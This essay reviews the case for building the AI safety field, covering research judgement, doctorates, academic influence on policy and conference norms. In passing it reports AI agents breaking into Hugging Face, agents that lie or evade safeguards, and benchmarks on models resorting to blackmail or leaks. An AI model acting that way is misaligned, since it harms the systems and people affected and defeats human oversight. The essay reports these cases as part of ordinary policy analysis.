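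Chandra and colleagues still think people must set the direction of research. In their experience, agents that have to propose new problems focus on details that physicists find uninteresting. The agents are also bad at switching to an easier but equally interesting problem when the first proves too hard. The researchers stress that they have not measured this.

All of these tests score judgements against an outcome or answer, which hard-to-supervise tasks lack. To find out how much that matters, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of their tasks. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the human level to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The experts had also been able to see the scoring method, so models might lose no more than people do when a problem has no clear measure of success.

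In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) came closest to testing judgement about safety research. They had an AI write research proposals, asked experienced safety researchers to score them, and selected 92 pairs in which one proposal clearly outscored the other. Other researchers preferred the higher-scoring proposal an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 did little better than guessing.

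Opus 5's results suggest that skill at measurable research does not automatically carry over to judging research proposals. It was about as efficient as the best human attempt on Jaffe and Sherburn's four tasks, yet it could hardly predict which safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. In a LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, one of the benchmark's creators says it is unclear how far progress on one hard-to-verify test carries over to others, and thinks models would already be much stronger if such transfer were easy. With only 92 pairs of proposals, each model's score could be off by about ten percentage points, and the gap may have narrowed since August.

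However, *TASTE* also casts doubt on the human experts. Before discussing the proposals, researchers agreed only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion and the removal of less confident scores, and to 77% among the pairs of proposals with the widest gaps between them. So experts agree about the clear cases, and mostly after discussing them. Even when they agree, they may be wrong, because nobody has carried out the proposed projects to see which ones helped.

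### More reviewers or different ones

If experts often disagree, a company might ask more of them, which works well when their mistakes are independent. Suppose each reviewer catches half of the serious errors in a body of research. Five independent reviewers would together miss about 3% of them. But if the reviewers share the same training, and a fifth of the errors are ones that nobody with that training would catch, the five would miss about 21%, and adding another fifty would not bring that below 20%.

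Bowkis and colleagues list shared human biases as one source of correlated error in a safety assessment. AI safety is at some risk of such errors because many of its researchers read the same forums, attended the same few programmes and work on a small number of research agendas. A training programme that teaches one set of ideas to a thousand students could make the field much larger while adding little to its ability to find mistakes.

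This favours recruiting people who think in different ways. Bowkis and colleagues point out that forecasters and the engineers who write safety cases already have methods for combining correlated evidence. People from those fields could start much sooner than a new doctoral student, although they would need to learn enough about AI to understand the work they review.

### How long people would be needed, and how many

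The supervised period, in which AI does most of the research but people still direct and check it, could be short. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Someone who finished a fellowship in 2027 would have up to about a year to supervise research before then, while someone who began a doctorate that year would not finish in time. But the supervised period could also last much longer. Experts at the workshop behind *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, disagreed about how likely rapid and highly automated AI research was.

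If Bowkis and colleagues are right, the need for human judgement should last longer than these dates suggest. An AI that beats every human researcher on measurable tasks may still not be trustworthy enough to judge whether its successor is safe. But companies could stop relying on people before it is wise. Carlsmith notes that a company deciding how much to involve people will weigh a small gain in safety against falling behind its competitors. A deliberate slowdown or a legal requirement for human evaluators would prolong human supervision.

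The most damaging objection to using the argument to support large programmes is that the work might need very few people. If each of five leading companies needed 40 excellent judges of safety research, the total would be 200, and the field may already contain many of them. A defender can reply that nobody knows in advance who will develop good judgement. If one trained researcher in ten did, finding 200 would mean training 2,000. That reply is reasonable, but it depends on a success rate that nobody has measured, and it fails if the 2,000 would finish training too late.

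### Doctorates as training in judgement

Much of the practical disagreement is about whether people should do doctorates. Adam Gleave, an AI safety researcher, argues that they are usually the best way to become a research lead, someone who comes up with research ideas, chooses among them and decides how to respond to the results. A student working alone may spend six months finding out that an idea doesn't work. A good supervisor can often see this within a week and explain why, so the student gets far more practice at telling good ideas from bad. Gleave thinks this usually takes about five years. He also says that a doctorate teaches habits such as repeating experiments and reporting how uncertain the results are, which he often finds missing in safety research by people without such training. These habits are similar to the ones that gave Jaffe and Sherburn's best experts their advantage.

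He concedes that a typical doctorate teaches students to predict whether a project will succeed, but does very little to teach them to judge whether success would matter for safety. This is a large concession, because reviewers of automated safety research would mostly have to judge whether the work matters for safety.

Some critics think doctoral training is often bad in itself. One, replying to Gleave, says that many doctoral programmes teach poor methods and reward obscure writing, and that almost any other job is better preparation than working under a weak supervisor. Gleave agrees that students should avoid such supervisors, but says that most people he has seen do doctorates under them became fine researchers. He admits that universities may have selected people who would have done well anyway.

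*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, by someone who left a doctoral programme in Germany, disputes the claim about feedback. Projects last months or years, students may see their supervisor only once a week, and they often don't learn whether anyone will use the result until a project has ended. They also work far from the companies where urgent safety problems first appear, and a degree can take three to seven years. The author nevertheless lists research taste as a good reason to do a PhD, since students can try their own ideas and see them fail. A commenter replies that a doctorate is the easiest source of research funding for people without one, and that students can attend fellowships and safety programmes during it.

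One commenter on Gleave's post warns that "within ten years" could mean sooner than ten, so students should not count on five years of useful work after a five-year degree. Another replies that a doctorate may still be worthwhile if it makes someone's research three times as good but leaves half as long to do it. With that threefold improvement, a student who produces nothing useful before graduating does better with the doctorate if human research remains useful for more than seven and a half years from the start of the degree. If the student works at half the normal rate during the degree, the break-even point falls to six and a quarter years. Many doctoral students do safety research from the start, which would lower it further.

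AI is also making it harder to train new experts in the traditional way. Chandra and colleagues point out that some of their 50 problems would until recently have made good first projects for new researchers, who could learn the methods and obtain an original result. A supervisor can still set such a problem as an exercise, but an agent could now find the same result for a few dollars. If people acquire judgement by doing research that AI now does better, there may be fewer new experts just as the need to check AI's work grows, and field-builders would then have to teach judgement deliberately.

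One way to do this would be to adapt an experiment that Bowkis and colleagues propose for testing oversight. In it, one team has an AI hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team tries to find them with AI assistance. Students who practised on these collections would learn within days which errors they had missed, instead of waiting years to see whether a project mattered. The results would also show whether people with five years of training catch more errors than people with three months, and the case for slow programmes depends heavily on that difference.

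## Academic credibility as a route to policy

A doctorate can also give researchers standing with people outside their field. If governments listen to them because of it, academic field-building could pay off through policy even if AI systems take over most of the research. The argument has four steps:

1. University posts and peer-reviewed papers give safety researchers standing.
2. Governments that face a decision about AI they don't fully understand ask people with standing for advice.
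3. The advice changes laws, standards or decisions.
4. People who enter the field now will gain standing, or work for those who have it, before the most important decisions.

None of this requires transformative AI to arrive late, although an early arrival makes the fourth step much less likely.

In 1992, the political scientist Peter Haas gave the best-known account of the second and third steps. He used the term "epistemic community" for a network of experts who share values, beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and a policy goal. These networks gain influence when policymakers are unsure what their options would lead to and need someone to explain them. In Haas's main example, Mediterranean governments negotiating over sea pollution relied on ecologists and marine scientists, some of whom took posts in national administrations. The countries where these scientists were most established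 became the strongest supporters of pollution control.

Governments are uncertain about AI, so AI policy meets Haas's condition. Whether academic advice then changes anything has to be judged case by case, and the best-documented case is California's.

### The California report and SB 53

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener to regulate the most powerful AI models. Newsom then asked three people for a report on what the state should do instead: Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist; Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* with Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) and published the final version in June 2025. The report takes no position on any bill but favours making companies disclose more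 about safety, protecting whistleblowers, bringing in outside evaluators and reporting incidents.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, changed within weeks. The version introduced in February was largely a whistleblower bill, which disappointed some safety advocates, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. On 9 July Wiener announced amendments to expand it, and Encode AI (2025), an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, said they drew on the experts' recommendations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, *SB 53* (2025), says the bill "seeks to implement the report's recommendations". Newsom signed it on 29 September. The largest developers must now publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

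The people who changed the text credited the academics. But SB 1047 already contained reporting and auditing requirements, so the academics did not supply the main ideas. They seem to have made some of those ideas acceptable to a governor who had rejected them a year earlier, which is the effect academic credibility should have if the argument is right.

But the bill also became much weaker. SB 53 was narrower than SB 1047 from the start, and amendments to satisfy opponents cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Bommasani and colleagues had called third-party evaluation a key instrument, but the final bill only makes large developers describe how they use it. Newsom might have signed a bill this mild without any report, and nobody can tell from one case whether the report or the weaker bill explains his decision.

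Newsom also chose the experts, and Li had lobbied against SB 1047. Academic standing makes someone more likely to be asked for advice, but the politician decides whom to ask and can usually find people with standing on either side of a dispute.

### The European code and the international panels

The European Union's AI Act imposes legal duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and a voluntary code of practice explains how to meet them. Experts could apply to lead the drafting, and in September 2024 the European Commission appointed 13, including Yoshua Bengio, who won the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning; Rishi Bommasani of Stanford; and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament (Euronews, 2024). In July 2025, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues produced the code's safety chapter, which covers risk assessment, security and incident reporting (*Code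 of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025). The Commission and the AI Board have since confirmed that the code is adequate (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

These experts had more direct influence than the Californians because they wrote the text. But the Act already encouraged the Commission's AI Office to draw up a code, so someone else would have written one if they hadn't. They also took input from more than 1,000 companies, academics and other interested parties. They therefore influenced the details of the rules, which can matter a great deal, but measuring that influence would require knowing what other drafters would have written.

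It is harder to trace any decision to the *International AI Safety Report*. Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park asked for a shared evidence base, the British government commissioned the report, and Bengio became its chair. In the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) summarise the science with advice from people nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. They deliberately make no specific policy recommendations, which probably helps so many governments to accept the report but gives lawmakers little to copy. The report has visibly influenced other experts who then influenced a law, since the California report took its definition of AGI from the first edition.

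The newest body is the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly established in August 2025. It has 40 members, and Bengio chairs it with Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel published its first assessment in July, days before governments met in Geneva to discuss AI. In September it published a brief on the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The panel's press release for the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), warns that stopping this incident does not guarantee that people will keep control of more capable agents. The documents were well timed, but they are only a few months old, and diplomats may read them without changing any decisions.

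### When the experts built their standing

The four cases are not independent, because many of the same people worked on them. Bengio led or helped to lead three of the bodies and reviewed a draft for the fourth. *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) lists all 13 people who led the drafting of the European code, and six of them also had a role in the California report or the 2026 international report.

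| Person | European code | California report | International report, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Chair of a working group | Reviewer | Chair |
| Rishi Bommasani | Vice-chair | Lead writer | Writing group |
| Marietje Schaake | Chair of a working group | None listed | Senior adviser |
| Daniel Privitera | Vice-chair | None listed | Special adviser to the chair |
| Markus Anderljung | Vice-chair | Reviewer | Informal reviewer |
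| Anka Reuel | Vice-chair | Writing group | None listed |

The cases of Bengio and Li may mostly show how much one very eminent scientist can do after deciding to work on AI risk. Bengio's standing comes from decades of research on neural networks, and Li's comes largely from ImageNet, the collection of labelled images her team released in 2009. Both became famous for making AI more capable, and neither trained in a safety programme, so their careers are better evidence for persuading established scientists to take up safety than for training students in it.

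Governments also gave little notice. California's experts had nine months from the governor's request to their final report, and the European drafters had about as long. That is too short to train a professor, so governments chose from existing experts. If the decisive laws and agreements come before 2030, someone who starts a doctorate in 2027 will have no academic standing to contribute. Even on graduating, they will probably be too junior to chair a panel.

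But not everyone on these bodies needed decades to get there. Bommasani was first author of the 2021 paper that introduced the term "foundation model", and became a vice-chair of the European code three years later. Sharing4Good's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reproduces the Commission's biographies, which list an associate professor among the chairs and a postdoctoral researcher among the vice-chairs. Someone halfway through a doctorate could plausibly reach that level in two or three years, particularly in a new subject with few established experts.

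### Junior researchers who draft and brief

Defenders of field-building can also argue that the well-known experts who chair reports rarely write them alone. They need others to find evidence, draft chapters, answer reviewers and brief officials, and junior researchers can do much of this without being well known themselves. The Mediterranean scientists Haas studied also owed some of their influence to jobs in government departments.

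In the 2026 international report's contributor list, 17 of the 24 senior advisers are at universities, compared with only 11 of the 24 people in the writing group. The rest of the writing group come mostly from think tanks, non-profits and research institutes, and one lists no institution. Professors appear to supply much of the report's authority, while people with many kinds of jobs write the text. That makes the timing objection less serious, because a good drafter can be useful within a year or two. It also makes the university less important, because more than half of the writing group have no current university post.

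The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, runs a fellowship that bypasses universities. Its announcement, *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026), reports 3,700 applicants for the 2026 programme. The fellows will develop detailed proposals on subjects such as biosecurity, the AI safety workforce and how the government evaluates frontier models.

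The 3,700 applications show that many people want to do this work, and suggest that programmes like this one are short of places rather than of interested people. They don't measure whether fellows have any effect on policy. When the announcement came out in late October 2026, it was too early for the new fellows to have changed a law. A better test would be to count how many of the earlier cohorts' proposals reached a bill or an agency's rules, then ask the officials involved whether they would have done the same anyway. Without a count like that, the claim that junior staff change policy is plausible, but the main evidence for it is lists of names at the front of reports.

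### Whether policy needed academics

In 2026 people without academic posts did much to make AI a higher priority for governments. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, employees of several companies asked the US government to support efforts to pace AI development, and members of both parties in Congress backed a bill that would let the government shut down dangerous systems. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute now test models themselves, so ministers can get technical advice from their own staff. The break-in at Hugging Face may have had more effect than any of these. If incidents and company leaders can influence policy this much, academic standing isn't needed to get governments to act.

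Academic credibility could still be necessary once a government decides to regulate, because it needs people to write the rules and it would be awkward to let the companies write their own. Anthropic supported SB 53, but its support could not have reassured a legislator who suspected that the bill favoured large incumbents. An academic with no stake in an AI company can offer that reassurance. On this view, a burst of political attention makes independent experts more useful. These experts need not all be academics, though. The people who drafted the European safety chapter describe their experience as a mixture of industry, academia and policymaking.

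Ajeya Cotra, in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, gives a more general reason for policy to wait for science. Scientific institutions accept only certain kinds of evidence, which makes them slow but allows people with very different starting beliefs to agree on the result. Cotra is much more worried about AI than most people, but still guesses that loosening the link between science and policy is more likely to lead to vaccine bans than to thoughtful AI safety rules.

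Scientific consensus can take decades to form, which is the obvious problem with this route. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide would warm the planet, and the UN's climate panel published its first report 94 years later. Cotra thinks that applying such conservative norms to AI has a serious chance of getting people killed. A consensus on AI might form much faster because each new model brings new evidence, including thousands of public examples of agents that lie or evade safeguards. If so, having more researchers to test and debate that evidence could give governments a scientific basis for strict standards sooner. This is probably the best policy argument for expanding the academic field, since it depends on the work of many ordinary researchers rather than the fame of a few. But they would have to produce that evidence in the next few years, so the argument applies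 most to people who can already run experiments.

The California report suggests that panels needn't wait for certainty. In it, Bommasani and colleagues advise legislators to use predictions, simulations and historical comparisons as well as observed harms. An expert who is willing to say this can lend credibility to a risk that is still speculative.

### What academic careers reward

The need to earn academic standing constrains what researchers work on. *The role of academia in AI Safety*, a forum essay from around 2022, argues that the community should make AI safety a respected academic field. One commenter replies that researchers who have to publish will study what they can do with current systems and pick quick subproblems, instead of trying to understand the central difficulties. The commenter thinks academia might solve alignment in 100 years, but the world needs a solution in 10.

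Another commenter says funders can judge a grant for a particular professor's safety project on its merits, like any other grant. But if they endow a professorship in AI safety, the commenter warns, the university may spend the money on work its professors would have done anyway and label it "AI safety" in the press release. This warning seems sound for anyone who funds slow field-building, since an endowment is about the slowest option.

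The essay defends publishing because it forces people to offer concrete solutions to concrete problems. Critics assumed that AGI would be quite different from the machine learning systems of the time, so work on those systems looked like a distraction. That objection looks much weaker now, because the systems that do research today descend directly from the language models of 2022, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face showed a real system pursuing a harmful goal. The complaint that researchers choose easy subproblems has held up better, because journals still reward results that authors can finish and measure.

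Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, has the related worry that rewards for novelty and quick publication favour methods that improve average performance, whereas safety depends on rare failures. Navaie examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. With so few papers, and only Navaie coding them, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as 28%. Even so, a minister who hears that a safety claim is "peer-reviewed" may easily overestimate how thoroughly it has been checked.

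Many safety researchers avoid academic publishing because of its pace. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI "is like three years in the rest of the world". In the same article, David Krueger, a professor in Montreal, gives three reasons he has heard from researchers who don't publish in the usual places: they don't know how to write machine learning papers, they are too busy, and everyone they want to talk to already works with them. The last is a reasonable excuse for someone who only wants to solve a technical problem, but a poor one for anyone who hopes to influence governments, because officials don't work with these researchers and need some other way to tell who is reliable.

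### A small community with a lot of influence

Haas thought that shared beliefs help experts influence policy, because a group that agrees can give clear advice. Critics of AI safety see the same agreement as a danger. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues study the field as an epistemic community and describe how effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety brought several groups together. They examine four ways the community develops and spreads these ideas: online community-building through career advice and web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Most of these are also standard tools of field-building, so field-building may spread the same blind spots among policy advisers as among reviewers of AI research.

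Money and friendship also tie the community together. Transformer, which discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, reports that Coefficient Giving has put more than $205 million into work on transformative AI since January 2024. Several of METR's researchers came from the companies whose models it evaluates. Transformer also quotes researchers who think research on AI scheming could repeat the mistakes of ape language research 50 years ago, when scientists who hoped to find language read too much into what the apes did. A small, overlapping set of authors writes most of the papers on scheming, and they already expect powerful AI soon.

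These ties can damage credibility whether or not they affect anyone's judgement. Four days after the UN panel published its brief, the journalist Nafeez Ahmed reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic (*UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, 2026). Governments find an expert panel useful largely because they can present it as independent, so accusations like this one threaten the credibility that academic field-building is supposed to provide.

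One reasonable reply is that a field few people worked in for a decade was bound to be close-knit, and that people who know each other can share results quickly. The official panels are also broader than the community critics describe. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, both contributed to the 2026 international report. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) repeat the criticism that the field's ties to effective altruism exclude outsiders, but add that AI safety has since taken in wider perspectives, such as technical work on governance.

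The same researchers surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety and ethics, about 70% of them in academia, and found that technical researchers collaborated less across disciplines and tended to place less value on research on human subjects. Moving safety work into computer science departments would therefore fix only part of the problem. A funder who wants advice that governments will trust might do better to support a tenured statistician, lawyer or political scientist who wants to work on AI safety, because that person already has standing and could join a panel next year.

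## Changing what machine learning researchers treat as normal practice

Few machine learning researchers will advise a government, but all of them help decide what counts as good work in their field. A research norm is a practice that researchers expect of one another and enforce, mostly informally. It shows in what reviewers require before they accept a paper, what courses teach, what gets someone a job and what colleagues disapprove of. One of Navaie's examples is the expectation that other people can replicate a finding.

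A thousand people could publish on deception in language models without changing the norms of the wider field. Norms could also change without one extra safety paper, if people who make models faster or cheaper began to check routinely whether their changes made the models less safe. That would influence researchers who never intend to work on safety, which no training programme can do directly.

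### How field-building could change a norm

Field-builders usually start with individual researchers. A professor who takes safety seriously trains students, the students review papers and later hire others, and eventually enough of them sit on conference committees to change the written rules. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, has pursued this deliberately. In a hiring notice for the centre, oliver z described its goal as a world in which most machine learning researchers know the arguments about AI risk and a significant proportion work on safety. The centre's *CAIS Field Building* lists workshops, competitions, fellowships and courses as ways to reach that goal.

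Researchers pass existing norms to the next generation in the same way. Bo and colleagues interviewed a doctoral student who said their adviser only wanted to improve benchmark scores and reach AGI. The student planned to work the questions they cared about into a thesis that looked like ordinary AI research. Another interviewee's mentors opposed any research on human subjects.

But a practice can be common without being a norm. In a survey by the same researchers, respondents on average rated career and publication pressures as minor obstacles to studying people, well below lack of time and money. One interviewee said a computational paper cost under $1,000, while another had lost the grant for a neuroscience study that would have cost $300,000. If researchers run benchmarks mainly because benchmarks are cheap, persuading reviewers to value other methods will not change much.

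### What conference papers can and cannot show

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) measured how much safety research the main conferences accept. They collected the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences: four in machine learning, three in language processing and three on AI ethics and society. A language model sorted the papers into safety, ethics, reliability and everything else, keeping doubtful cases in the first two groups. A second model reread those two groups and dropped any paper in which safety or ethics was only a side note. That left 2,182 safety papers over six years.

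| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6,946 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 10,736 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 14,513 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 20,160 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

The number of safety papers rose 38-fold. The conferences nearly tripled in size over the same period, so the share of papers about safety rose about 13-fold. Ethics papers stayed at 5 to 7% of the total throughout, and safety papers overtook them in 2025.

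Silva and Oduro checked 2,182 abstracts of safety papers to see whether the research deals with harm to Black people, and none named Black communities. Only 11% mentioned harm to people or social groups. About 94% of the papers relied on automated metrics such as benchmark scores, and 38% analysed the internals of models. Around 1% studied people, and fewer examined deployed systems. Safety researchers seem to have adopted the habits of machine learning researchers more than machine learning researchers have adopted theirs.

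Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its failures) and alignment training made up 72% of the papers. Scheming and deception, control, dangerous-capability tests and biological risk together accounted for 28 papers in six years. The total output on those topics is larger, because the count leaves out workshop papers, preprints and company reports, which suit researchers who find conferences too slow.

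Silva and Oduro's definition of safety makes the growth look steeper because it counts only research on highly capable systems. A researcher's work on fooling image classifiers in 2020 therefore counts as reliability, while the same person's work on attacking language models in 2025 counts as safety. An earlier study with a broader definition had labelled 1,882 of the same papers as safety, and Silva and Oduro's first model labelled only 27% of those as safety.

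Reviewers at the leading conferences clearly accept safety as a legitimate subject, but they may not expect anything new from researchers who work on other subjects. The best evidence that they do would be ordinary papers that include a routine safety check. Counting safety papers by their abstracts would miss these, because their abstracts would mention safety only in passing or not at all.

### A rule that NeurIPS introduced and then loosened

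In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, tried to change a norm by requiring every submission to include a statement of its broader impact, covering both good and bad consequences for society. *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers in Assessing, Articulating, and Addressing the Potential Negative* (2024) dates the idea to March 2018, when Brent Hecht and colleagues proposed making the consideration of harmful effects part of peer review.

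The requirement to include a broader impact statement came with little guidance. The organisers promised not to reject a paper solely because of its statement, but warned in the call for papers that they might reject papers on ethical grounds. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) cites a survey of 50 researchers in which authors called the statement a "burden", although most had spent less than two hours on it.

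*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words. About 10% of authors effectively opted out, for example by writing "Not applicable", and in theory papers the figure was 25%. Authors used words for benefits more often than words for harms. Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 of the statements closely and found that some mentioned no negative consequences. Others were thoughtful, and the longest, in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, ran to more than 4,000 words.

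NeurIPS dropped the separate statement after one year. In *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021), the programme chairs explained that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. The checklist that replaced the statement included a question about whether authors had discussed possible negative impacts. They could answer "no" without risking rejection, and the chairs told reviewers to reward candour.

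This is still roughly the case. NeurIPS (2026) requires the checklist but no impact section, and ethics reviewers can comment on a paper but not reject it. A statistics paper from November 2026, *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026), shows how little work it can take to answer the checklist's impact question. It answers "No" and explains that it briefly discusses positive impacts but does not address negative ones. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) criticises the checklist for teaching researchers that ethics is a matter of bureaucracy.

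The checklist worked much better on a narrower point, the disclosure of data workers' pay. *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (Hawkins and Mittelstadt, 2023) looked at NeurIPS papers whose authors had hired people online to label or produce data. In 2020, 4 of 34 papers disclosed what the workers earned. In 2021, when the checklist first included a question about hourly pay, 26 of 48 did. The checklist also covered approval by an ethics board, but the share of papers that mentioned one rose only from 18% to 19%. This is probably because authors can look up what they paid after finishing a study, but need ethical approval before they start.

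Even this success changed what authors wrote more than what they did, because disclosing low pay does not raise it. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) tested that difference directly at ICLR, another leading conference, where reviewers can flag a paper for ethical problems. Flags rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. The researchers found 446 flagged papers that reappeared in public after being withdrawn or rejected. Authors had changed nothing relevant in 217 of them and had mainly changed the wording in another 153. They had changed methods or procedures relevant to the complaint in only 76, or 17%.

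Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the rejection. The 17% could understate what flags achieve, because the sample leaves out accepted papers and abandoned projects. It could also overstate their effect, since some authors might have made the same changes anyway. Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors disclose earlier flags when they resubmit, and that ethics review start before data collection. Stanford researchers had already built a similar review in 2020, which applicants must go through before they receive certain research funds.

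The NeurIPS rule did spread to the main language-processing conferences. ACL Rolling Review, which handles their submissions, based its checklist largely on the 2021 NeurIPS version. In *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), it announced that it would publish the completed checklists alongside accepted papers. Committees can evidently copy each other's rules within a few years, but copying the form does not make authors take the question seriously.

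### How much of the growth field-building can claim

ChatGPT is the obvious rival explanation for the rise in safety papers. OpenAI released it in November 2022, and the largest proportional jump came between the 2023 and 2024 conferences, after researchers had had time to write papers about it. ChatGPT gave thousands of researchers a system to attack and study, and gave companies a commercial reason to pay for such work. Governments also began setting up safety institutes in 2023, and philanthropic funding grew.

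The papers' topics fit this explanation. Work on red-teaming, alignment training and safeguards grew along with chat models, while agent foundations, which has little to do with ChatGPT, went from about 6 papers in 2020 to about 8 in 2025. If field-builders had driven the growth, one might also expect more than 28 papers on the catastrophic risks that most concern them.

Programme figures set a rough limit on how many of these papers one organisation can take credit for. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #45*, its computing cluster supported 77 safety papers in 2024. Even if all 77 were among the 580 at the ten conferences, which is unlikely, they would be 13% of the total. Some of the researchers would have found computing power elsewhere. A full estimate would have to add the papers supported by every other programme and subtract those that would have been written anyway.

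The flat share of ethics papers is the best evidence that ChatGPT was not the only cause of the growth in safety papers. Chatbots drew attention to bias and privacy as well as to jailbreaks, so a general surge of concern should have increased work in both fields. Field-builders may have given safety its advantage by having supervisors, problem lists and workshops ready when interest arrived. Company hiring could have had the same effect. Safety may also have benefited because red-teaming produces the numerical results that machine learning reviewers like.

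Several comparisons would help to separate these explanations:

- The share of safety papers among papers about language models. If one in ten such papers concerned safety both before and after ChatGPT, the growth of language-model research would explain the rise by itself.
- Universities that already had an active safety group in 2022 against similar ones that had none. If field-building prepared the ground, safety papers should have grown faster at the first kind.
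- People whom a fellowship narrowly accepted against people whom it narrowly rejected. The two groups should be about equally able and motivated, so a later difference in their output would mostly be due to the fellowship.
- Researchers whose safety grants have ended. If they return to their old subjects, money was holding them in the field.

None of these would detect a change of norms outside safety research. To detect one, someone would have to sample ordinary papers, course outlines and job advertisements from 2020 and 2025 and count how often they call for a safety test or knowledge of safety methods.

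Until someone makes these comparisons, it seems reasonable to attribute the timing of the growth mostly to ChatGPT, and a minority of the growth itself to field-building. That minority could still be valuable. If field-builders caused even a tenth of the 2025 papers, they were responsible for 128 papers, nearly four times the whole field's output in 2020.

### When safety research tracks capability

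Growth in safety research is less valuable if much of the new work only follows general improvements in AI. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues gave that name to the practice of presenting capability progress as safety progress. Several of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, so the criticism came from people involved in field-building.

They gathered the scores of 26 chat models on a set of capability benchmarks and combined these into one capability score per model, using the weighted sum that captures the most variation among the models. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking, where 100% means the same order and 0% means no relation.

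MT-Bench, a common test of how well answers match human preferences, had a 78.7% correlation with general capabilities, and Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, had a 62.1% correlation. Ordinary capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. A company could therefore improve its "alignment" scores by training a larger model. A high correlation means that a property would probably improve without any safety research, so a researcher who works on it adds less. The property may still be important, since capable models may really make fewer accidental mistakes.

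Later studies give a more mixed picture. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of an agent's actions and labels them safe or unsafe. The headline score, F1, had a correlation of 0.76 with a test of general knowledge, but the share of safe records that a model correctly labelled safe had a correlation of only 0.16.

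The headline score also has a basic flaw. F1 combines precision (the fraction of "unsafe" labels that are right) with recall (the fraction of unsafe records that the model catches). Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, which gives

F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) ≈ 0.69.

That beats five of the 21 models with valid results, all of which were actually telling some safe records from unsafe ones.

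On other tests, more capable models do worse. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.44 between models' general knowledge and their avoidance of blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of 40 benchmarks, found preliminary signs of the same pattern in several of them. But on *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents plan long tasks safely, more capable models generally did better. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives a reason to expect both results: a model such as GPT-5 can help design a weapon, which GPT-2 was too weak to do.

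So the dilution objection is right about only some safety research. It applies most clearly to alignment training that researchers judge by human preference. Alignment training of all kinds makes up 18% of the conference papers. The objection is weaker against interpretability, the largest topic, although a paper on model internals can be irrelevant to safety for other reasons.

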